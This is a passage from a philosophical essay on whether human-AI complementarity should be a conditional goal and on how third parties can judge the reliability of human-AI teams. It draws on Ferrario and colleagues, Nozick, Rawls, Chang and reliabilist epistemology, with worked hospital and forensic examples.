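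When the person and the AI are fixed, increasing the complementarity gain is the same as improving the team. A defender could point out that most hospitals are in this position, because they have one AI system and want to get the most out of it. But "improve the team" already describes their aim. Comparing the team with the person alone and the AI alone only helps them decide whether to use the team at all.

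Moral philosophers have had a similar dispute, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry surveys. Philosophers can make almost any theory of right and wrong look like a theory about producing the best results. They rank the outcomes of the acts it permits above the outcomes of the acts it forbids, then tell people to bring about the top-ranked outcome. The new theory gives the same verdicts as the old one. Jamie Dreier regards the two as the same view in different notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. W. D. Ross had earlier objected to explaining an act's wrongness by the badness of its outcome. He held that if a broken promise is a bad thing, that is because breaking it was wrong.

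Ross's objection also applies to loss functions. A hospital that adds an enormous penalty for unfair treatment does so because it has already judged such treatment unacceptable. There can still be good reasons to express requirements this way. Seth Lazar recasts his own moral theory as a ranking of outcomes so that he can apply decision theory when the facts are uncertain. An institution might do the same with its requirements, but the formula would still contain them as conditions.

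A complete measure also needs a common scale. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions someone's goals must meet for a single reward to express them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point to one of these conditions, completeness, which requires a person to be able to rank any two outcomes. They doubt that this is always possible, and give happiness and justice as examples of values that may not be comparable.

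The best-known argument for such doubts appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry. Joseph Raz imagines someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were equal, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to, so they are not equal either. A hospital could face the same problem in choosing between a team that misses fewer cancers and one whose patients can always find out who is responsible for a decision. If catching one more cancer a year wouldn't make the first team the better choice, no pair of numbers can represent the overall value of the two teams, because one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another.

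Philosophers dispute this argument. John Broome thinks such cases show only that "better than" is vague, and others think people don't know enough to see which option is better. A hospital can also simply decide what weights to use. It needs only a ranking to choose among three options, but to average losses over many cases or subtract costs from gains, it must also decide *how much* better one result is than another. The appeal to a common scale is therefore the weaker reply to the objection, because it shows only that a complete measure requires judgments few institutions have made. The reply that complementarity would be a verdict holds even if an institution makes all of those judgments.

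### What defenders can keep

Few researchers have argued that complementarity overrides every other goal. Donahue and colleagues value it as an incentive to adopt a human-AI team, not as a condition of success, and they allow that how someone arrives at a prediction may matter more than the error rate. Even Campagner and colleagues, who treat complementarity as the main objective, cite Ferrario and colleagues approvingly. Researchers disagree partly about which goal to put first.

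The point about incentives is sound. The case for keeping a person involved depends on contested views about law, dignity or the value of human judgment when the AI alone is more accurate than the team, but not when the team is more accurate than either member.

A simple shared metric also makes it harder for researchers to overstate their results. Anyone can calculate it from three error rates on the same cases, and it shows when a study has overlooked how well the AI does alone. If each research group chose its own values and weights, it could choose the ones that made its system look good.

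Ferrario and colleagues want designers to keep reporting whether their teams achieve complementarity, along with the size of the gain, how stable it is and what it costs. They advise regulators not to require complementarity, because companies would then optimize for a yes-or-no comparison and neglect the reliability of the whole process. The results could be bad. In the example of the two systems for sale, a company could satisfy such a rule by withdrawing system X and selling hospitals system Y.

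## What does it mean for the goal to be conditional, and how can it be weighed?

Calling complementarity a conditional goal can mean three things. Other values might set limits that a team must respect however large its gain. They might be weighed against the gain, so that a large enough gain outweighs them. Or the gain might be worth nothing unless those values are present. A hypothetical choice between two protocols shows how much it matters which meaning is used.

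A hospital's doctors can consult an AI system under protocol P or protocol Q. The hospital measures errors among all its patients and within one group it has served badly in the past. Its policy is that no group's error rate may exceed 8%.

| | All patients | The group |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 8% | 11% |
| AI alone | 7% | 10% |
| Protocol P | 5% | 9% |
| Protocol Q | 6% | 7% |

Both protocols achieve complementarity, with a gain of 2 points for P and 1 point for Q. Suppose the group makes up 200 of every 1,000 patients. P then leads to 50 errors, 18 of them in the group, and Q leads to 60, 14 of them in the group. If the hospital chooses Q over P, 4 fewer people in the group and 14 more people outside it get a wrong diagnosis.

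### Limits that no gain can buy off

If the 8% limit is a constraint, the hospital rejects P and chooses Q. It would do the same if P's overall error rate were 2%.

The best-known defense of constraints comes from Robert Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick held that nobody may kill an innocent person, even to stop someone else from killing three. If the only reason not to kill were to reduce the number of killings, killing one to save three would be right. Nozick thought people's rights are "side constraints", which restrict what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations of rights. Similarly, a hospital might be able to free enough money to bring two clinics under its limit by breaking the limit in a third. It would do so if its aim were to have as few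 breaches as possible, but not if it treated the limit as a side constraint.

Nozick's reason was that people are separate. A benefit to one person doesn't make up for a loss to another, because no larger being experiences both. This counts against adding up everyone's errors, but it doesn't clearly favor Q, because the 14 extra people misdiagnosed under Q are separate people too, and benefits to others don't make up for their losses either. The hospital can borrow the form of a side constraint from Nozick, but it needs its own reasons for protecting this group and for setting the limit at 8%.

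There must also be a goal for the constraint to limit. In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) describes a *lexical order* of principles, in which people must satisfy the first principle before they consider the second. He compares this to maximizing one thing on condition that the earlier principles are fully met. A lexical order works only if the earlier principles make definite demands that people can meet. "No group above 8%" is such a demand. "Make the group's error rate as low as possible" isn't, because the hospital could always try to lower it further, and overall accuracy would matter only for breaking ties. The hospital would then have to reject protocol Q in favor of a protocol with error rates of 6.9% in the group and 20% overall. Rawls thought a lexical order can't in general be strictly correct and offered it as an approximation.

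Nozick allowed a possible exception to constraints for avoiding "catastrophic moral horror", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that his book doesn't explain why rights should win in all other cases. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from protecting people "to some extent" to protecting them "entirely". The objection seems fair, because a reason to give people some protection against the general good isn't yet a reason to give them complete protection.

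Nozick also considered a weaker rule that lets someone infringe another person's rights without consent if they fully compensate that person. This still differs from an ordinary trade-off, because the compensation has to go to whoever bears the loss. Fewer errors among other patients would not compensate a member of the group for a missed cancer.

### Values with a rate of exchange

Suppose instead that the group's error rate is one consideration to weigh against others. The hospital could choose the protocol with the lower score on

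$$\text{overall error} + w \times \text{group error}$$

where *w* is the extra weight it gives to the group. P scores $5 + 9w$ and Q scores $6 + 7w$, so P wins when *w* is below 0.5, Q wins when it is above 0.5, and they tie at 0.5. The 8% limit plays no part. With a weight of 0.2, the hospital would choose P even though P breaks its policy.

With 200 group members in every 1,000 patients, a weight of 0.5 treats one error inside the group as being as bad as 3.5 errors outside it, which is the ratio of the 14 errors Q adds to the 4 it prevents. The ratio is this high because the group's errors already count once in the overall rate, and each error also changes the rate of a small group substantially. The weight is easy to misread as counting the group half as much as everyone else, so a committee that readily agrees to 0.5 might object if it saw the 3.5 ratio.

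Rawls argues that weights are an essential part of any view about justice. Two managers who both care about accuracy and fairness will choose different protocols if one uses a weight of 0.4 and the other 0.6. If neither can give reasons for their choice of weight, Rawls writes, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end".

### Conditions that switch value on

The hospital might also think that a lower error rate has no value unless every group's rate is at or below 8%. It would then reject P, as it would if the limit were a constraint, but it would think that it gave up nothing of value by doing so.

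Philosophers have long discussed the idea that value can be conditional. *Value Theory* (2014) gives as an example the claim that pleasure is good only when a morally virtuous person feels it. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 2012) explains how something can be good for its own sake and still depend on a condition. It separates whether people value a thing as an end or as a means from whether the thing's value comes from itself or from its relation to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes Korsgaard's example of a gorgeously enameled frying pan, which people may value for its own sake, but only because it is useful. Someone might likewise value human-AI teamwork for its own sake, as a practice in which human skill still matters, but only if it works.

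Jonathan Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, goes further, arguing that even a thing's intrinsic value can change with its context. In his wider theory of reasons, an "enabler" is a circumstance that isn't itself a reason but allows something else to be one. In the earlier example of a hospital that scored predictions against billing codes, a valid target would have been an enabler. Predicting illness instead of codes makes a low error rate a benefit, rather than adding a second benefit to it.

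Others think that things keep their value in a bad context, and that the context adds something bad of its own. G. E. Moore held that when someone enjoys another person's pain, the pleasure is still good, but the combination of pleasure and pain is bad enough to outweigh it. Moore's followers might score the pleasure at +5 and the combination at −8, while Dancy's might score the pleasure at −3. Both total −3, so the two sides disagree only about whether the situation contained anything good. *Two kinds of holism about values* sides with Moore, partly because Dancy's view multiplies values needlessly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* raises another problem for Dancy. If context can change the value of the parts, it isn't clear why the pleasure becomes bad instead of the pain becoming worse.

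The disagreement affects whether the hospital has a reason to keep looking for a better protocol. If P's extra accuracy had value, the hospital lost something by rejecting P and has a reason to look for a protocol that keeps the accuracy without failing the group. If the extra accuracy had no value, the hospital lost nothing by giving it up and doesn't have that reason to look.

Suppose protocol Q didn't exist and the law ruled out using the AI alone. If the hospital rejected P, it would go back to unaided doctors, who make 80 errors per 1,000 patients, 22 of them in the group, compared with 50 and 18 under P. It is hard to believe that preventing 30 errors is worth nothing when 4 of them are in the group that the limit protects. A valid target is a much more plausible condition for an accuracy gain to have any value than a group limit is, though a group limit may still be a sensible constraint.

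### Which of these do Ferrario and colleagues mean?

Ferrario and colleagues don't choose between these readings, and their paper contains evidence for more than one. They write that complementarity is attractive "only when it is achieved subject to constraints" on other values. This sounds like Nozick or Rawls, but "only when" could also mean that the gain is worthless unless the condition holds.

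They then describe the other values as evidence that a team is reliable. This evidence works differently, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. After restating the need for constraints, they say that a team with limited complementarity can still be partly reliable if the rest of the evidence is strong, for instance if the people involved are accurate and the validation is strict.

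Ferrario and colleagues also allow the reverse. In one example, a mathematics student named Jack uses a chatbot that nobody has properly tested for the task. Jack checks its work against textbooks, and the two regularly correct each other's mistakes. They rate the pair's overall reliability as low, but they think a classmate still has some reason to accept its answers. If proper testing were a constraint, a good record of corrections couldn't make up for its absence.

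They also say that the weight of each kind of evidence depends on context. They subtract costs from the complementarity gain using an exchange rate, λ. One item on their list of evidence, "normative performance trade-offs as epistemic constraints", concerns whether the balance between missed cases and false alarms meets the standards of the field.

Much of this fits together if we separate two questions. The first is how far someone should believe a team's answers. That depends on all the available evidence, and one kind of evidence can compensate for another. The second is whether an institution may use the team at all, which can depend on fixed requirements. The institution can then trade off costs among the teams that meet those requirements.

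Ferrario and colleagues list fairness audits and accountability alongside accuracy and staff training as indicators of reliability. A hospital that combined these indicators into one score could let an excellent accuracy record make up for having nobody accountable. They would presumably object, since their checklist asks designers to document each item rather than add the items up. But they don't specify which items can compensate for each other, so an institution that uses the checklist has to decide that for itself.

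### Ways to choose when several values matter

A hospital can often narrow its options without agreeing on any weights. If a third protocol, R, has error rates of 6.5% overall and 7.5% in the group, Q is better on both. R is *dominated*, and the hospital can discard it. This is safe only if the comparison includes everything that matters. If time also matters and R takes half as long as Q, R is no longer dominated. Discarding dominated options rarely leaves just one, and here it leaves both P and Q.

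The hospital could then set a threshold and rank whatever passes it. With a limit of 8% for any group and a preference for the lowest overall error, it would choose Q. This method doesn't need an exchange rate, and staff can find out in advance what they have to achieve. But a protocol with an 8.1% error rate for one group fails however good it is otherwise, and measurements are seldom that precise. If the hospital tested P on 200 members of the group and found a 9% error rate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%. It would need to test about 3,100 members for a 9% result to clearly rule out a true rate of 8%. Sometimes no option passes, and the threshold doesn't help the hospital choose among them.

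A weighted sum always produces a ranking, even when every option is bad, but it can miss good compromises. Suppose the hospital develops protocol T, with error rates of 5.6% overall and 7.9% in the group. Neither P nor Q dominates T, since T is better than Q overall and better than P for the group. If the hospital applied its 8% limit and then minimized overall error, it would choose T. But T never has the lowest weighted sum, whatever the weight, because P scores lower when *w* is below about 0.55 and Q scores lower when *w* is above about 0.44. A committee that used only weighted sums would therefore never select T, even if most of its members thought it the best compromise.

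Some values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that they "lack a common measure" (Ruth Chang, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, 2013). A weighted sum needs a common measure, so a hospital without one needs another way to choose. Constraints don't depend on incommensurability, because a hospital can put a number on a benefit and still refuse to trade a right for it.

The careers in law and music in Raz's example may be like this, neither better nor equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether a choice between such options can be justified. On one view, the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative, so neither career qualifies. On a more permissive view, which the entry calls "maximization", it is enough that no alternative is better, so the person may choose either.

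Chang offers a third possibility, that the options are comparable but "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, may be on a par in creativity, meaning that neither is more creative but they aren't exactly equal either. To show that the two can be compared, she imagines a sculptor clearly less creative than Mozart, then a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. She argues that no single small improvement could make the comparison with Mozart impossible. She thinks a person can choose between options that are on a par by committing to one, which creates a new reason to stay with it.

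Without some commitment of this kind, a series of reasonable choices can lead to a bad outcome. Suppose the hospital considers P and Q incommensurable and starts with P. It later switches to a slightly worse version of Q, and then to a slightly worse version of P. Each switch looked permissible, but the hospital now has a worse protocol than it started with. John Broome answers that someone who chooses law over music has also chosen it over any lesser career in music, and should stand by that choice or openly repudiate it. A hospital can follow this advice by recording which options it has rejected and why, and checking new proposals against that record.

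Raz and Chang mostly discuss people choosing for themselves, but a hospital chooses for its patients, so it matters more who takes part in the decision. John Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that many decisions about AI have a range of acceptable answers and no single best one, and that people rightly care about how an institution reaches a decision as well as the result. Ferrario and colleagues suggest consulting experts, affected people and oversight bodies to set an exchange rate, which assumes that a reasonable rate exists. The same people could instead compare P and Q directly, choose one and publish their reasons. They may well agree on a protocol without agreeing on how many errors outside the group equal one inside it. The drawback is that another committee might choose differently for similar patients. Tasioulas sees the same tension in criminal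 sentencing, between leaving room for judgment and treating like cases alike.

### Is every goal conditional?

A critic could say that the thesis is empty because every goal is conditional. Immanuel Kant held that only a good will is good without qualification. If Kant was right, health, knowledge and accuracy are conditional goods too, and Ferrario and colleagues have shown only that complementarity is like every other good except a good will.

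The critic is partly right. By itself, the claim that complementarity is conditional rules out little except treating complementarity as the only standard. It becomes informative when someone specifies the conditions and what happens if a team fails them. For example, "No team may exceed an 8% error rate in any group, whatever its gain" is a substantial claim. Reasonable people can reject it, and anyone who accepts it has to give up protocol P.

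Whether more complementarity is better also depends on the circumstances. Other things being equal, a more accurate team is better, but a team with a larger complementarity gain may not be, as the choice between systems X and Y showed. So even before considering fairness or cost, someone who hears about a large gain needs to know whether it is large because the team performs well or because its members perform poorly alone.

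### Which treatment suits which value?

Staff time and money are the best candidates for weighing. Hospitals already trade minutes for accuracy when they decide how long an appointment should last, and few people would think it wrong in principle to accept a slightly higher error rate to see many more patients. If time were a strict limit, going one minute over could rule out any improvement, however large. But giving every minute the same weight ignores that a doctor's eleventh hour of work is more dangerous than the second, so a cap on working hours can be used alongside the weighing.

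Legal requirements are better treated as constraints, since a hospital can't justify breaking the law by making fewer errors. They also pass Rawls's test, because they are usually definite and achievable. The requirement that an identifiable person answer for each decision can also be treated as a constraint. The objection is that accountability comes in degrees, and that insisting on a second signature during a disaster could lead to deaths. A hospital can write an emergency exception into the rule in advance, which is safer than letting staff decide under pressure whether a gain is large enough to justify ignoring the rule.

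Limits on errors within a group are harder. If errors are simply added up, a small group can lose every time because it contributes so few of them. Rawls holds that justice doesn't allow a larger sum of advantages for many to outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few, and a limit protects against this. But a rigid limit can harm the people it is meant to protect, as it would if the hospital rejected P when the only alternative was unaided doctors. A reasonable compromise is to enforce the limit whenever some available option meets it. If none does, the hospital could choose among options that leave no group worse off than it is now, while it looks for something better. P would pass that test, since it lowers the group's error rate from 11% to 9%.

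How a value should be treated can also depend on the setting. Tasioulas suggests that in cancer diagnosis, getting the right answer may be all that matters, largely regardless of whether a person or a machine produces it. In criminal sentencing, a robot judge might be less biased than a human one but still sacrifice the important ideal of reciprocity between fellow citizens. Having a human decide could therefore be a minor consideration in diagnosis but a constraint in sentencing. Others would say that even in court, sparing enough people an unjust sentence could outweigh that ideal. Tasioulas doesn't claim that there is always one right way to balance such values.

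A valid target comes closest to being necessary for a gain to have any value, but even validity can be a matter of degree. Billing codes are somewhat related to illness, so a team that predicts them better may find a few more sick patients. If the relationship is moderate, a hospital should give the gain less weight. If the codes mostly reflect who can afford treatment, predicting them better could direct care away from the people who need it.

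## What else must be true before the team's answer deserves belief?

A dermatologist uses an AI system to examine a mole and tells the patient it is harmless. The patient never saw the system's output and couldn't have judged it. A judge who receives an AI-assisted forensic report is in much the same position, and so is a manager who receives an AI-assisted forecast. Each has to decide whether to believe an answer without being able to check how the human-AI team reached it.

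Ferrario and colleagues approach this problem through *process reliabilism*, a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. In its simplest version, as Beddor explains in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (2026), a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Eyesight and memory usually qualify, while guesswork and wishful thinking don't. A reliable process can sometimes fail, so a person can be justified in believing something false. Goldman gave no minimum success rate because he thought the ordinary idea of justification was vague.

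Under this theory, a patient can be justified in believing a diagnosis without understanding how it was made, just as people can rely on their eyes without knowing how eyes work. But the theory also makes justification partly a matter of luck. Suppose two patients read the same leaflet and meet equally confident dermatologists, but only one of their clinics has a reliable process. Only that clinic's patient is justified in believing the diagnosis, and neither patient can tell which clinic is reliable. A patient deciding what to believe therefore also needs evidence that the process is reliable.

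### From eyesight to software

*Computational reliabilism* applies Goldman's theory to computers. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, contrasts it with the view that people should justify an output by tracing how the software computed it. For example, a system called BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Someone who favored transparency would point to the biological links in the system's data that led it to the drug. Durán would look for *reliability indicators*, which are pieces of evidence that the system is reliable.

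People already judge microscopes this way. They rely on the optics, the observer's skill and a scientific community that can challenge the observer's reports.

Durán defines reliability as a tendency to give right answers across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet, so a good track record is not enough. Duede (2022), in *Novel Epistemic Categories*, also denies that past success alone can justify scientists in relying on deep learning models.

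Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using about 1,850 ID photos. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which means that, given one random photo from each group, it would rate the criminal's face as more criminal about 95% of the time. When the researchers retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the photos.

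Durán still thinks this network could not justify anyone's belief that a stranger is a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no information about either.

A high score can also mislead because it's possible to get one without examining the cases. Adler imagines a factory inspector named Smith who plays video games instead of looking at the widgets, but is still right more often than a respected colleague. Similarly, if 3 moles in 1,000 were cancerous, a clinic that called every mole harmless would be right 99.7% of the time and would miss every cancer.

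### Treating the team as the process

Ferrario and colleagues extend the theory from AI systems to human-AI teams. They assess the process of carrying out a task with a particular AI system under a fixed protocol, and each consultation is one instance of that process. A third party, such as a patient or a judge, is justified in believing the team's answer if and only if a reliable process of this kind produced it. An AI system that is unreliable by itself can therefore be part of a reliable team, for instance if the protocol sends doubtful cases to a second reader. A team can also be unreliable despite using a reliable system if the user has no training.

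Schmidt and Blatt's *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (*Minds and Machines*, 2026) also includes the person in the assessment of reliability. It objects that earlier versions of computational reliabilism attributed reliability to the software alone, although a belief forms only when someone interprets the output. Its example is KIARA, a project developing rescue robots for hazards such as dirty bombs. The robot's radiation map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects. A police officer who knows this will be careful in a contaminated laboratory, while an untrained officer might take a clear map to mean that the room is safe. The same map can therefore be part of a reliable process for one officer and an unreliable one for the other.

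Schmidt and Blatt also think that responsible people need reasons to believe that a process is reliable, which the patients in the two clinics lacked. Since most people can't judge this themselves, Schmidt and Blatt would have independent certifiers assess the process, including how well users understand the system's limits. Certification would give patients a reason to believe the process is reliable, but only if the certifiers are trustworthy. Schmidt and Blatt think people in liberal democracies can usually trust them because experts and the public are free to expose their failures, but that freedom is only reassuring if someone actually checks the certifiers' work.

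### What counts as evidence

Ferrario and colleagues adapt Durán's three families of reliability indicators to teams. One family covers performance in use, including the team's error rates, whether those rates stay stable, whether people override the AI when they should, and complementarity.

The team's method must also meet the standards of its field. The team must predict the right thing, unlike the hospital that scored its predictions against billing codes. The team's stated confidence should be calibrated, and the AI system should give no answer when it is too uncertain. Someone should also have tested the process under the conditions in which people will use it, which usually means with patients from outside the hospital that developed it.

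The remaining conditions are institutional practices, such as training people to recognize the AI's typical mistakes, monitoring results, recording overrides and making someone responsible for outcomes. Controlling updates is especially important for teams. If doctors have learned that the system often mistakes scars for tumors, and an update fixes that but introduces a different fault, their old habits will lead them to override good advice and accept bad advice.

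Durán mentions Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults led to overdoses, as a case where several of these protections were missing. Its makers hadn't tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, its operators weren't trained to respond to them, and it had no backup to prevent an overdose when the software failed.

### What past complementarity adds

Ferrario and colleagues describe complementarity as "evidential rather than constitutive" of reliability. A clean driving record is evidence that someone drives safely, but driving safely means handling the road well, including roads they haven't driven on yet. Similarly, a record of outperforming both members is evidence that the team's protocol works. Still, in the earlier example, Team A achieved complementarity without being accurate, and Team B was accurate without achieving it.

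It's unclear how much this evidence should matter to a patient who already knows the team's error rate. Suppose a clinic's team errs on 3% of cases, the dermatologist alone on 8% and the AI alone on 5%. If the patient knows nothing else about the case, the diagnosis has a 3% chance of being wrong, whatever the other two rates are.

Ferrario and colleagues answer that complementarity supports the claim that either member would have been less reliable alone. This could matter if conditions change. A second clinic might have an AI that errs on 3% of cases and a dermatologist who accepts every recommendation. The two clinics would be equally accurate at first. If an update then raised the AI's error rate to 10%, the second clinic's error rate would also rise to 10%, while the dermatologist in the first might catch some of the new mistakes.

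Past complementarity may therefore be better evidence of how a team will cope with change than of whether today's answer is right. But this holds only if the gain came from the dermatologist noticing the AI's mistakes, and an evaluator can't tell that from the size of the gain.

### The dermatologist, the student and the forensic examiner

Ferrario and colleagues apply their theory to three examples. In one, an experienced dermatologist regularly uses an AI system that classifies skin images as benign or malignant. The dermatologist reviews disagreements, consults colleagues and attends courses on the technology. The developer has published many studies of the system, and the clinic regularly compares the accuracy of its dermatologists, the AI and the two together. A patient has every kind of evidence for believing the result. But since all the evidence points the same way, the example doesn't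 show what to do when evidence conflicts.

The case of Jack, the mathematics student with the poorly tested chatbot, is harder. Jack checks textbooks, has the chatbot produce alternative calculations, and tries unusual cases. His classmate Lloyd, who forgot to do the homework, asks for Jack's answers just before the deadline. Lloyd's only real reason to accept them is that Jack and the chatbot have a stable record of correcting each other.

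That record may be less impressive than it looks, because Jack knows about the mistakes that he or the chatbot caught but not the ones they both missed. To find out whether the pair achieves complementarity, someone would have to mark a set of exercises done by Jack, by the chatbot and by the two together.

The remaining example is Clarice, a forensic examiner who compares short, noisy recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. She uses a speaker recognition tool that gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recordings would be if they came from the same speaker than from different speakers. The tool gives a result only under conditions where it has been validated, such as a suitable recording length and a voice that isn't heavily disguised.

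Clarice and the tool are both accurate and usually agree, so working together improves the results only slightly. Each extra round of comparison takes her time, and she has to document it well enough to withstand cross-examination. Pursuing small gains in accuracy can therefore postpone hearings and add to the backlog. The laboratory accepts such gains when they take little extra work but doesn't aim for them. It relies mainly on peer review, proficiency tests, control of software versions and clear rules about when the tool must not be used. Ferrario and colleagues think these safeguards give a judge good reason to accept the laboratory's reports.

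Jack's pair has complementarity but little other evidence of reliability, and Ferrario and colleagues rate its reliability as low. They say Clarice's pair can be highly reliable despite having little complementarity, since it has almost all of the other evidence. They call complementarity a "central" indicator, but in their examples it counts for less than the other evidence.

### Which process is the patient relying on?

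Philosophers have long objected that reliabilism doesn't specify which process to assess. This is the *generality problem*. Beddor gives the example of someone who sees a dog through a window. The process could be vision, vision of a dog, or vision of an animate creature in good light on a Tuesday afternoon. These may have different success rates, so the belief that there is a dog could be justified under one description but not another.

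The patient with the mole has the same problem. Suppose the photograph of the mole is blurry, and the clinic has these records.

| Description of the process | Errors | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dermatologists at the clinic using this system | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |
| This dermatologist using this system | 6 | 300 | 2% |
| This dermatologist using this system on blurry photographs | 2 | 25 | 8% |

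The last row fits the patient's case best, but it has so few cases that the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. The first row gives a much more precise estimate, but for a process less like the patient's case.

Ferrario and colleagues partly solve the problem by defining the process as one in which the task, protocol and AI system stay the same but different qualified people can take part. Ferrario and colleagues would therefore presumably use the first row. Schmidt and Blatt want to know how reliable the process is for the particular kind of person using it, which points toward a narrower description.

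Both can be reasonable, depending on the decision. A regulator approving the system for a whole clinic needs to know how it performs with the clinic's dermatologists in general. A patient should prefer the narrowest description that makes a real difference to the error rate and covers enough cases to estimate that rate. This rule is useful in practice, but it doesn't solve the philosophical problem of which description is correct.

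Rival theories have the same difficulty. One of them says that a person knows something only if their belief would also have been true in similar situations. Baker-Hytch's *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism* quotes Timothy Williamson, one of that theory's leading defenders, acknowledging that it has to specify how similar the situations must be. Anyone who uses a track record to judge a new case has to decide which past cases are relevant.

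### Can anyone judge reliability from the outside?

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three further problems. The paper became a chapter in the same 2026 book as Durán's.

One problem is explaining how the various indicators justify believing a particular output. A respected company may have built the dermatologist's AI system, but it isn't clear why that should make today's diagnosis more credible. Ferrario and colleagues reply that claims of reliability need many kinds of evidence, which outsiders can examine and dispute. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain why any of the evidence is relevant. A better reply would show how each indicator affects errors. If dermatologists who take a course catch more of the AI's mistakes, the course is good evidence. If nobody can show a similar connection for the company's reputation, that reputation should count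 for little.

Alvarado also argues that judging a system's reliability requires attention to its internal features. Ferrario and colleagues say that knowing these features is often optional. Schmidt and Blatt take a middle position. They agree that full transparency may be impossible or too expensive, but they want developers to give certifiers a "construction model". This would list the system's main components and design choices, the problems the developers expect, and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt argue that a certifier can't anticipate what errors the system might make without some information of this kind.

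A well-known image classifier supports the middle position. It was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves, but it relied on snow in the background. An outsider could have discovered this by testing it on huskies in snow, without examining its internal workings. But they would first have had to suspect that snow mattered, which is much easier after seeing which parts of the image influenced the classifier.

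Finally, failures can be hard to diagnose from outside. Ferrario and colleagues answer that monitoring, expert review and control of updates can let people detect failures and act on them. A clinic that notices a rise in errors can stop using a system without knowing what went wrong. That protects future patients, but the clinic can't be confident it has fixed the fault until someone finds the cause.

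### Rare but grave errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a few terrible mistakes can undermine an algorithm's reliability even if it is almost always right. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this argument with software that identifies criminal suspects from their faces. Even if one misidentification barely changes the software's success rate, Humphreys thinks it can be serious enough for people to stop considering the software reliable.

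Durán replies that some grave errors are bad luck. If a random glitch produces a terrible result once, the software may still be reliable. Durán suggests running the software again under similar conditions to find out. If the same grave error recurs, it probably isn't random.

Under this test, most errors by image classifiers count as systematic, because most classifiers give the same answer every time they receive the same image. If such a classifier misdiagnoses a mole, it will repeat the mistake on every run. The test is also hard to apply to a team, since a dermatologist who looks at the same image again will probably remember the first diagnosis.

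For systematic errors, Durán looks for what was wrong with the evidence of reliability. There are three possibilities:

- The evidence may hold only in some conditions. Face recognition software that works well on uncovered faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Durán would suspend the judgment that it is reliable until the masks come off or the developers adapt it.
- People may have relied on the wrong evidence, as Wu and Zhang did when they treated accuracy as enough. They should then replace it with better evidence, even if that means they can no longer believe the results.
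- Important evidence may be missing. NarxCare, software that estimates patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Durán would have doctors and researchers scrutinize such results and let their judgment override the other evidence.

The third answer works best when the process is a team. If doctors check the patient's records whenever NarxCare raises a flag, they may form reliable beliefs about their patients, but that doesn't make NarxCare itself reliable. Durán would reserve such checks for critical cases, because checking every output would defeat the purpose of the software.

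Many of these errors are rare only when the process is described broadly. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 37 seconds into its flight because it reused software from Ariane 4, which couldn't handle the new rocket's higher horizontal velocity. The software had a good record on Ariane 4 but would have failed on any flight like this one. NarxCare could also repeat its mistake with anyone whose pets take similar medication. In these cases, Humphreys's objection is partly the generality problem again, and an evaluator can answer it by identifying the conditions in which errors are common.

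Other grave errors may be rare in any usefully defined group of cases, and testing is unlikely to reveal them. If an error occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it. A hospital would need about 30,000 cases without such an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1 in 10,000. Few hospitals could run a test that large, so hospitals also need to know what the system was designed for and have a plan for when it fails.

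Durán admits that these answers probably don't cover every grave error, and suspects that Humphreys is asking for more certainty than any theory can provide. His suspicion seems right if Humphreys means that one error always makes a process unreliable, since every doctor would then be unreliable too. But Humphreys is right that a success rate alone is too crude a measure when some errors are much worse than others.

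### How reliable is reliable enough?

People should also demand more evidence when an error would be more serious. Schmidt and Blatt use a familiar example from philosophy, in which someone remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays and so decides not to wait in line on Friday. If missing the deadline would mean a small fine, it seems natural to say that they know the bank will be open, but if it would be disastrous, it seems they should check first. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that the success rate required for reliability rises with the moral stakes. Sullivan similarly argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that the risks of being wrong raise the standard for testing a model against external evidence.

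Other philosophers think that only evidence, not the stakes, affects whether a belief is justified. They can say that the person in the bank example has an equally good reason to believe in both cases, but shouldn't act on the belief when the stakes are high. Both sides would tell a hospital to require a lower error rate for diagnosing cancer than for predicting missed appointments.

### Does fairness make an answer more credible?

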